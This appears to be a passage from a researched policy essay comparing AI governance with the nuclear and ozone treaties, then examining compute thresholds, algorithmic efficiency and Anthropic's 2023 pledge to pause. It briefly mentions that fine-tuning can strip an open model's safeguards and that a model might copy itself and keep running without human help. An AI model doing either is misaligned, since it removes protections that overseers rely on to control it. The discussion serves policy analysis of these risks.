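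The dispute with Iran became public in 2002, when an exile group, rather than inspectors, revealed a secret enrichment plant. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment and widened inspections, but the United States abandoned it in 2018. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade. That month the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published a statement on a further American attack on 28 February 2026. The response came from states that were strong enough to use force, and the inspectors lost much of their access as a result. But other governments had learned from the inspectors' measurements how much enriched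 uranium Iran had.

### How the ozone treaty changed incentives

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. A country that gave up CFCs would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone else, so each country had a reason to let others go first.

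The Montreal Protocol initially required rich members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required them to stop production almost entirely by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. Members also could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later could not sell CFCs to them. They had to refuse products from those countries that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

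A simple calculation shows why these limits mattered. Suppose that joining costs each country 3 units, and that exclusion from the entire world market would cost it 10. If members account for a share *m* of that market, a country that stays out saves 3 and loses 10*m*, so every country prefers to join once *m* exceeds 30 per cent. Without the trade limits, staying out always saves 3, however many others have joined. The real protocol was to enter into force only once its members represented at least two-thirds of world consumption, so the trade limits were likely to affect outsiders from the first day. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives the trade limits much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership.

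Trade limits alone would have threatened poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem and were just beginning to buy refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first and asked for money. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, which uses contributions from rich countries to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined the treaty within about two years, and the fund has since approved more than 4 billion dollars in projects.

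Substitutes made it affordable to stop using CFCs. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when tighter regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives would have cost more. It resumed the work in 1986 as controls became likely, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Many electronics firms found that they could save money by cleaning circuit boards with water or not cleaning them at all. As with solar power, the prospect of regulation helped produce substitutes that made it cheap to comply. Some of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those too.

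The treaty's members have phased out more than 99 per cent of the production and consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to the World Meteorological Organization. In the 2022 scientific assessment, scientists projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. American scientists ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, although weather affects its size each year. The treaty has also survived a serious violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

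### Power and institutions

Political scientists disagree about whether treaties like these have effects of their own. Mearsheimer (1994) makes the realist case in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. He starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some ability to attack others, no state can be certain what others intend, states want to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. No assumption alone makes states aggressive, but together they give each state reason to fear the others, rely on itself and seek as much relative power as it can.

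Cooperation then faces two obstacles. States care about relative gains, so a government may refuse a deal that gives it 10 and its rival 15, because the rival could later turn the difference into military strength. They also fear cheating, especially over weapons, where a secret violation can quickly shift the balance of power. Mearsheimer accepts that states cooperate and that rivals sign arms control agreements, but he thinks powerful states write the rules to suit themselves, so institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and matter "only on the margins". NATO, the Western military alliance, helped to prevent a third world war, but he gives most of the credit to the balance of power between the two superpowers and sees NATO as an American tool for managing it.

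The NPT fits this description in some ways. It favours the five states that already had the bomb, and the two superpowers wrote most of it because neither wanted more nuclear rivals. The ozone treaty is a weaker test of Mearsheimer's theory, since CFCs had little military value. He says the rival theory, liberal institutionalism, deals with cases where states' interests don't fundamentally conflict.

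*The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) is the main reply to Mearsheimer. Keohane and Martin agree with him that states are self-interested, that the world they act in lacks enforcement, and that power and interests shape institutions. They argue that institutions still make a difference under a given distribution of power and interests, and that their effect varies with those conditions. They also note that governments put a great deal of money and reputation into institutions such as NATO, which would be strange if the institutions made no difference.

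Keohane and Martin argue that institutions work mainly by providing information. Realists expect a state that is unsure about its rivals to plan for the worst. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its neighbour is building a bomb. Suppose also that inspectors would catch such a programme 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance falls to just under 5 per cent (0.04 ÷ 0.84). The balance of power is the same, but the government may now decide that it doesn't need its own bomb. Keohane and Martin add that institutions help states choose between several acceptable deals, and that information about how the gains are divided can also ease the worry about relative gains.

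Mearsheimer calls institutions "merely an intervening variable", meaning that power acts through them. An institution still matters if powerful states would not have achieved the same result without it. The NPT had no effect of its own only if the United States and the Soviet Union would have stopped the same countries from getting nuclear weapons anyway. They might have managed this with some of their allies, but it is harder to believe that they would have got inspectors into more than a hundred countries without the treaty.

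In 1990 Mearsheimer predicted that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat, but Keohane and Martin point out that by 1995 it was preparing to admit new members. It has since grown to 32 members. NATO's survival after the Cold War counts against the idea that institutions merely reflect the balance of power, although an institution can survive without keeping the peace.

Ronald Mitchell's study of oil pollution at sea, which Keohane and Martin cite, provides better evidence. Captains often ignored limits on how much oil tankers could discharge, which were hard to check, but shipowners followed rules requiring a certain tank design, which were easy to check in port. Both kinds of rule involved largely the same countries and interests, so differences in power can't easily explain the difference in compliance.

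Logan's *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions* quotes Mearsheimer's answer that liberal institutionalism has been "swallowed up" by realism because it now admits that institutions depend on power. That may be right about the labels, but it doesn't settle how large an effect institutions have. Jervis, Nau and Schweller discuss a stronger possibility than either side's starting point in an exchange about international order. Institutions may change actors and their incentives, rather than just resist outside pressure for a while before giving way.

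### Credit that a treaty did not earn

In *Institutions Matter?* (2004), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that if an institution can arise and survive only under certain conditions, its apparent effects may be effects of those conditions. In the extreme case, the conditions would have produced the same outcome without the institution. Treaties are especially open to this doubt because states choose whether to join. If a treaty attracts only states that would have avoided the banned activity anyway, every member will comply even though the treaty has changed nothing.

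Suppose that 90 countries join a treaty against nuclear weapons and none of them builds a bomb, while five of the ten that stay out do. If none of the 90 ever wanted a bomb, the treaty prevented nothing. But suppose instead that only 80 of them never wanted one, and the other ten joined under pressure. If inspections stopped five of those ten from building a bomb, the treaty prevented five bombs. The numbers of members, outsiders and bombs are the same in both cases.

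Let H₀ mean that a country would build a bomb if it stayed outside the treaty, and H₁ that it would build one as a member. The observed difference between outsiders and members has two parts:

P(H₀ | outsider) − P(H₁ | member) = [P(H₀ | member) − P(H₁ | member)] + [P(H₀ | outsider) − P(H₀ | member)]

The first bracket on the right is the treaty's effect on its members, and the second is the difference that would have existed without it. The observed difference is 50 percentage points in both imaginary worlds, but the treaty's effect accounts for none of it in the first and about 5.6 points in the second.

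CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* applies this to the real treaty. Some members had no interest in nuclear weapons and joined for the civilian technology and the good opinion of others. Some wanted the weapons but joined under pressure from allies, and then inspections and the threat of sanctions kept them from building any. Others joined under one government, and a later government with nuclear ambitions found that leaving would be too conspicuous. Governments in the last two groups have good reason to pretend they belong to the first. A proper experiment would assign membership at random or replay history without the treaty. Since neither is possible, the article suggests that the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a fundamentally unidentified question.

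Researchers published 13 statistical studies of the treaty and proliferation before 2016. Six found that members were less likely to pursue or get nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There are few cases of proliferation, and historians often don't know when a secret programme began, so recoding a handful of events can change a result.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for self-selection into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They used a number of variables to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty. They then paired country-years (one country in one year) that were similar on this and other measures, except that one country was a member and the other wasn't. If the estimated probability of ratifying captures how much a government wants nuclear weapons, the two halves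 of each pair should differ only in membership. In the matched sample, the estimated probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, a reduction of more than four-fifths.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the countries are matched. A government that secretly wants a bomb will try to look like one that doesn't, so two countries can match on every available measure and still have different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this but calculate that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. CSIS considers their result the most credible statistical answer so far but denies that it proves causation. Recent decades also offer few comparisons, because hardly any countries were still outside the treaty by the end of the 1990s.

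A treaty can also affect countries that haven't joined it. If inspections in one country reassure a neighbour outside the treaty, the neighbour may give up its own programme, and a comparison of members with non-members will miss that benefit. Sanctions raise a similar problem. Reviewers of a book by Nicholas Miller, in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for security scholars, note that leaders anticipate sanctions before deciding whether to pursue the bomb. Threats that deter them leave little trace, while the sanctions that governments do impose often fall on the leaders who were least likely to give in. Counting visible successes and failures therefore makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

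Selection also makes it hard to judge the effect of the ozone treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the country about 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of about 1.4 trillion, even if no one else joined. On those figures, the United States would have cut CFCs without a treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries' early reductions were what one would expect from governments following their own interests. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA arrived at a far larger estimate of the harm avoided by simulating a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. Two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065 in that simulation. But it compares the treaty with no regulation at all, and laws that countries would have passed anyway would have prevented some of that harm.

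The strongest evidence that the treaty itself had an effect comes from countries that had less reason to act alone. China and India stayed out when they had little to gain from joining, and joined once the treaty included funding for them. They acted out of self-interest both times, but the treaty's funding was what made joining worthwhile.

Keohane and Martin concede that institutions rarely vary while everything else stays constant. They suggest studying places where conditions changed quickly but institutions did not, or where similar shocks hit regions with different institutions. Neither method is as good as an experiment. AI treaties do not yet have a record that could be studied this way, so the best available guide is how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals.

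### How AI compares

The fullest comparison is in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper by a single author. Dasdan compares AI with past agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is harder to control. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, agrees that AI lacks many of the features that made past weapons bans possible.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | AI |
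|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Partial: a powerful ally's protection | Good and often cheap | Few for the most general systems |
| Verifiability | Fairly good for declared material, weaker for secret sites | Good: instruments can detect emissions in the air | Poor for software, better for large groups of chips |
| Number of suppliers | Few for enrichment technology | Few large chemical companies | Few for advanced chips, many for models |
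| Private gain from defecting | Military, with little to sell | Small savings | Commercial and military |

Dasdan lists the absence of substitutes among AI's disadvantages. This is most convincing for a system that could do almost any intellectual work, because whatever matched it would probably bring the same dangers. It is less convincing for particular products, such as a tool that helps a hospital read scans. The hospital doesn't need a model that can also design a virus, so a treaty against the more general system would leave it with a usable alternative. An army or a company that wants an advantage over every rival has no such alternative. American nuclear protection gave countries such as Japan and West Germany some of the security that a bomb of their own would have offered, but no state has yet promised its allies an equivalent for AI.

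On verification, Dasdan goes further and speaks of "verification impossibility", which seems too strong. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied agreements that would cover AI development on thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of checking compliance could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. But that preparation includes developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing the owner's secrets. A model is also a file that someone can copy in hours, and using it releases nothing into the air that a distant instrument could detect. Even if inspectors detected every violation, other states would still have to decide how to respond, which is where the nuclear treaty failed with North Korea.

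Dasdan also counts low entry barriers against AI. Barriers are low for models that trail the best by a year or two, which many groups can train or download. But the most advanced chips come mostly from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and the lithography machines needed to make them come from one Dutch company, ASML. This supply is at least as concentrated as CFC production was in 1987. Suppliers lose control, however, when customers find other sources. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, for example, took enrichment designs from a Dutch firm and later sold the technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. AI developers can also get around a chip shortage by finding methods that need less computing.

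AI compares worst on the gain from defecting. A country that cheated on the ozone treaty saved a little on refrigerators, and a country that builds a bomb gets a weapon it hopes never to use. AI may bring both income and military strength. As a warning, Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years despite international talks on the governance of weapons. The example shows how quickly war can override good intentions. But neither side had signed a treaty limiting drones, let alone accepted inspectors, so it is weak evidence of how well such a treaty would hold in peacetime.

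Dasdan defines a structural tragedy as a situation in which, among other things, each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do. CFCs came close to meeting that condition until trade limits penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty. Members of an AI treaty could try the same method by refusing to sell chips to outsiders or buy their AI services. How well this worked would depend on how much a country gained by defecting. In the earlier calculation, a country gained 3 units by staying out and lost 10 if it was completely excluded from trade, so trade limits could make joining the better choice. If defecting on AI were worth 30, complete exclusion would not be enough, and the members would have to raise the penalty, reduce the gain by sharing the benefits of AI with those who complied, or catch the defector before it had a working system.

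## Computing thresholds and the falling cost of capability

The nuclear and ozone treaties cover physical substances that inspectors can weigh or detect in the air. Legislators writing the first laws on advanced AI needed something else to measure, and they chose training compute. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets one at 10^26. But if algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold will eventually have the capabilities that led legislators to adopt it.

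### What the thresholds trigger

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists safety evaluations and red-teaming among the duties that follow. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

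California requires a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when it releases the model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Exceeding either threshold is legal. The requirements are meant to make developers of powerful models take certain precautions, not to keep such models scarce.

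Compute has a practical advantage over capability as a legal test. A developer can calculate it before training starts, but can find out what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. Compute is also expensive, which exempts most universities and small companies. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that a dollar buys about 10^17 operations, so that 10^25 FLOP would cost 100 million dollars and 10^26 a billion. They took that price from 2021 hardware, and the same runs would cost less now. Large runs are also hard to hide. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.)

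Compute is only a proxy for danger. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that a single company can train two models that differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turn compute into test scores. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

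### What a law can change about scaling

The relation between compute and capability is the part of capability scaling that no law can change. Researchers usually describe it in terms of loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Gundlach and colleagues use this version, where C is training compute:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

An error of 1.7 remains however large the model gets. The rest of the error shrinks by about 30 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, from 0.14 at 10^25 FLOP to 0.10 at 10^26. In Mertens and colleagues' data, ten times the compute roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

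A developer that wants to go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP needs chips, electricity and money, and laws affect all three. A government can restrict the sale of chips, refuse permission for a power station, or make investors liable for damage. The formula would stay the same, but fewer developers might reach 10^26 FLOP.

Algorithmic efficiency is partly subject to law. Laws can affect how soon someone discovers a training method and how quickly rivals copy it, because both depend on research budgets, secrecy and access to computers for experiments. They can't change whether the method works, which depends on mathematics and data.

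### How fast a threshold erodes

Suppose a capability first requires C₀ FLOP, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement is C₀/g^t, so it reaches a threshold T after ln(C₀/T)/ln(g) years. A fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP therefore takes ln(100)/ln(g) years. Published central estimates of g range from about 3 to 60.

The estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold each year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), two of whom later co-wrote the Mechanize essay. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra data and a larger model. They estimated that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers round to 3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for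 the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a hundredfold fall would take 2.5 years at the fast end and 7.9 years at the slow end. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and omits the later training that produces reasoning models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and attributes the remaining improvement among frontier models to better methods. That improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by 6 each year. The estimate ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50 because the three families contain only 12 models and give different results.

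*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. For each level, Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it so far. The median rate of decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each level was about 60-fold. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it used many more words to reach its answers.

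| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Average progress in pre-training | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Progress at the frontier | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Scher, median | Catching up | 16 | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up | 60 | 1.1 years |

Progress at the frontier means how much better the leading developers' models would become if their compute stayed fixed. Catching up means how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing model. Catching up is usually faster, because the later developer knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance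 with 3 per cent of the compute. Catching up is the more relevant measure for a legal threshold, since the worry is that someone below the threshold will reproduce a capability that first appeared above it.

Scher's numbers are also the least certain. His individual results range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. One critic pointed out that newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and suspected that two unusually inefficient early models had inflated the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. He forecast that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its compute. The critic forecast about a thirteenth, so they disagree little in practice. Artificial Analysis, which compiles the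 index they used, has since revised it, so current scores can't settle the forecast directly.

The Epoch AI review's best guess is that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls 10-fold a year. Its 80 per cent interval is 2-fold to 50-fold, at which rates a hundredfold fall would take between 6.6 and 1.2 years. As a separate check, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 3.22-fold annual decline in the prices companies charge for running open models, at fixed performance and after adjusting for cheaper hardware, though this measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

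Even the slower estimates are a problem for legislators. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and at g = 6 the compute needed for a given capability falls more than 200-fold in that time. Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is the first that can seriously help an amateur to make a pathogen. An equivalent model would fall below the EU threshold after about two years at g = 3, or seven months at g = 60. It could fall below the California threshold as soon as methods improved at all. Cheaper hardware would also let more people afford to train such a model, though it doesn't affect a limit on operations. If chips also deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, the cost of the model falls a hundredfold in 3.2 years at g = 3 and in about one year at g = 60.

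### Where the efficiency gains come from

These calculations assume that g stays the same regardless of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. In its experiments, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM grew with scale. According to Epoch AI, that advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, and extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from all the innovations. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from better balancing model size against the amount of data.

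If this is right, much of the apparently steady stream of inventions comes from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports the related finding that the most important algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute keeps growing, and capabilities stagnate when that growth stops.

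A government that restricted large training runs might also slow the efficiency gains that would otherwise undermine the restriction. Existing thresholds don't restrict runs, so they do little to slow these gains. The evidence for this effect is also thin. The transformer experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks that better training data explains much of the measured progress, and notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Methods already published would also still spread under a restriction.

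### Whether small budgets catch up

*Meek Models* makes the most systematic argument that a limit on compute may not keep capability scarce. Gundlach and colleagues compare two imaginary developers. The first spends $1,000 on every training run, while the second starts with the same budget and multiplies it by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year, from the 2024 estimate). Effective compute, which counts improved methods as extra operations, grows 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second.

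The leader's advantage in loss after t years is

0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

where 0.85 is the part of the loss that both could still remove at the start. The gap widens at first, to about 0.20 after 3.3 years. Then it narrows, because the leader is running out of errors to remove while the small developer still has many. After ten years the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much and is ahead by only 0.09.

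After 20 years the gap is about 0.01, but by then the leader would be spending more than 100 trillion dollars on a run, about as much as the world produces in a year. The result depends little on that spending, since Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap barely changes if investment stops growing after five years. They conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to stop frontier capability from becoming ubiquitous, and that regulators would need to do much more monitoring or target other things, such as data and research breakthroughs.

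The conclusion depends on whether a small gap in loss means a small gap in what models can do, which may not hold for long tasks. Suppose one model completes each step of a task correctly 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. Over 100 steps, the first succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues likewise find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer when they require several correct answers in a row. They also acknowledge that their model may not apply to contests, where a slightly stronger player can win nearly every game, or to systems that learn by trial and error instead of imitating human text.

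Their data on real models are mixed. On one test, the gap between the best models and those costing 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) closed quickly. But when they used model size as a rough proxy for training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing. Getting cheap access to a good model is easier than training one cheaply, because a user can rent or download a model that somebody else paid to train.

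Mertens and colleagues also found that matching old capabilities came to require much less compute, while new ones still required enormous training runs. In their data, the least compute a major developer needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold over roughly two years, or about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. That is about 7-fold and 90-fold a year, close to the range in the table. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, and it accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance.

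### Open weights and gains outside the model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model without needing any training compute. How long capabilities stay scarce therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. A comparison from September 2026 suggests that a clear gap remains. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index, while SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi put its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, ahead of other open-weight models. Converting this 12-point gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 46 on the same version of the index.

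Even if the lag is a year, it is shorter than most of the erosion times in the table. Open models are also harder to control after release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and this can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. But the developer of an open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP must still meet the EU's systemic-risk duties, so the threshold can trigger an evaluation before the weights become public.

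Capability can also grow after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, distinguish improvements in the underlying model from three kinds of gain that come from outside it. Inference gains come from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. One such technique let a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's much larger o3-mini on some tests. Systems gains come from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gains come from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data.

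A threshold based on training compute doesn't measure any of these gains. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes obligations on inference. A model could pass its evaluation and become dangerous a year later because somebody wrote better software for it. Goemans and colleagues want governments to add rules for companies, cloud providers, AI agents and the systems that others build on a model. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has to comply with the current rules, but they argue for supplementing those rules rather than replacing them.

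### Who benefits from efficiency, and for how long

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), in reply to the erosion argument, that better methods also help those who own a lot of compute. Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^24, and methods then improve tenfold. The follower can now do what used to take 10^25 FLOP, and the leader can do what would have taken 10^27. The leader is still a hundred times ahead in effective compute and will probably discover new capabilities first.

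This is compatible with *Meek Models*, which concerns how much the hundredfold advantage is worth. Its worth depends on the type of harm. A software company with the best model may be able to protect people by finding and repairing flaws before criminals with an older model can exploit them. A lead offers less protection against a pathogen, because a model that can help to design one remains dangerous after a better model appears.

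The EU can also change its threshold without a new law. The AI Act lets the Commission amend it as algorithms and hardware improve, and Parliament and the member states then have a few months to object. *Beyond Training*, dated September 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. In California, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions.

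It isn't obvious whether the Commission should lower or raise the threshold. It would have to divide the threshold by g every year to keep covering a fixed capability, but raise it as training runs grow to keep covering only the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about 5-fold a year for the largest runs, which have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP. After two years, at g = 6, the first policy would require a threshold 36 times lower and the second one 25 times higher. A threshold that kept falling would eventually cover universities and small firms, most of whose models would be harmless. A treaty that banned runs above a threshold would face a harsher version of this problem, because governments would have to inspect ever smaller groups of chips.

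Another reply is that a delay is useful even if it ends. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which only a few large organisations have certain capabilities and can learn to make them safe. How long the window lasts depends on how much money people who might misuse those capabilities can spend. Suppose that a dangerous capability first needs 10^26 FLOP and that a criminal group can spend a million dollars, enough for 10^23 at the earlier price. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, the group could train its own version after 4.8 years at g = 3, or 1.6 years at g = 60. If companies that sell DNA needed three years to start screening every order, they would be ready in time in the first case and 17 months late in the second. If a developer published the weights of a suitable model, the group could use that model without waiting to train its own.

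Defences of this kind don't depend on a compute threshold. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that regulators pay too much attention to models and too little to the other conditions that produce harm. After the levees failed during Hurricane Katrina, the United States built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Screening DNA orders would help against a pathogen whether its designer had used a large model, a small one or a textbook. The people who run such defences can still use a threshold to work out what to prepare for.

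### What a threshold can still do

Even a capability that later becomes cheap will probably appear first in a very large training run. EU law requires the developer to evaluate the resulting model, and the developer may find the danger months or years before cheap versions exist. Governments can use that time even if they can't prevent the cheap versions. The threshold therefore helps by revealing dangers earlier, and how much it helps depends on whether the tests are good and whether anyone acts on the results.

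The duty to protect models from theft also remains useful. Peter Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could therefore get a model without waiting years for training to become cheaper. Unlike a capability test, this duty is useful only while the model is better than what people can already download, so it makes sense to apply it to the largest recent training runs.

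*Beyond Training* calls compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen", an easy way to pick out models that need a closer look. Thresholds can be imprecise in that role as long as regulators can also examine models below them. A missed model could do much more harm than an unnecessary evaluation, which costs a developer some money. The EU's AI Act leaves a gap here because, according to *Beyond Training*, it partly exempts models that a company uses only internally. California partly addresses internal use by requiring large developers to summarize its risks.

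A compute threshold would fail if a dangerous capability first appeared below it. Mertens and colleagues found that compute drives progress at the frontier, which makes this unlikely for general capabilities. But their data end in March 2025, and Epoch AI observes that models have since improved without much extra training compute, which makes it more likely. A specialised biological model could also be dangerous even if it was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's power to classify individual models would help only if someone had tested such a model and reported what it could do.

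## Anthropic's promise to pause and the pauses of 2026

The structural cause here is competition between developers. The laws on training compute make developers test powerful models and report on them, but don't make anyone stop training. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop on its own if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. Within six months it had paused some of its training anyway, and so had its rival OpenAI.

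### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first Responsible Scaling Policy on the American biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) specified the precautions required for a group of dangerous capabilities. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, counted as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

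Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level, so that one fourfold step could not overshoot it. If the warning came before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had them in place or had shown that the test was too cautious. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

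Anthropic's statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

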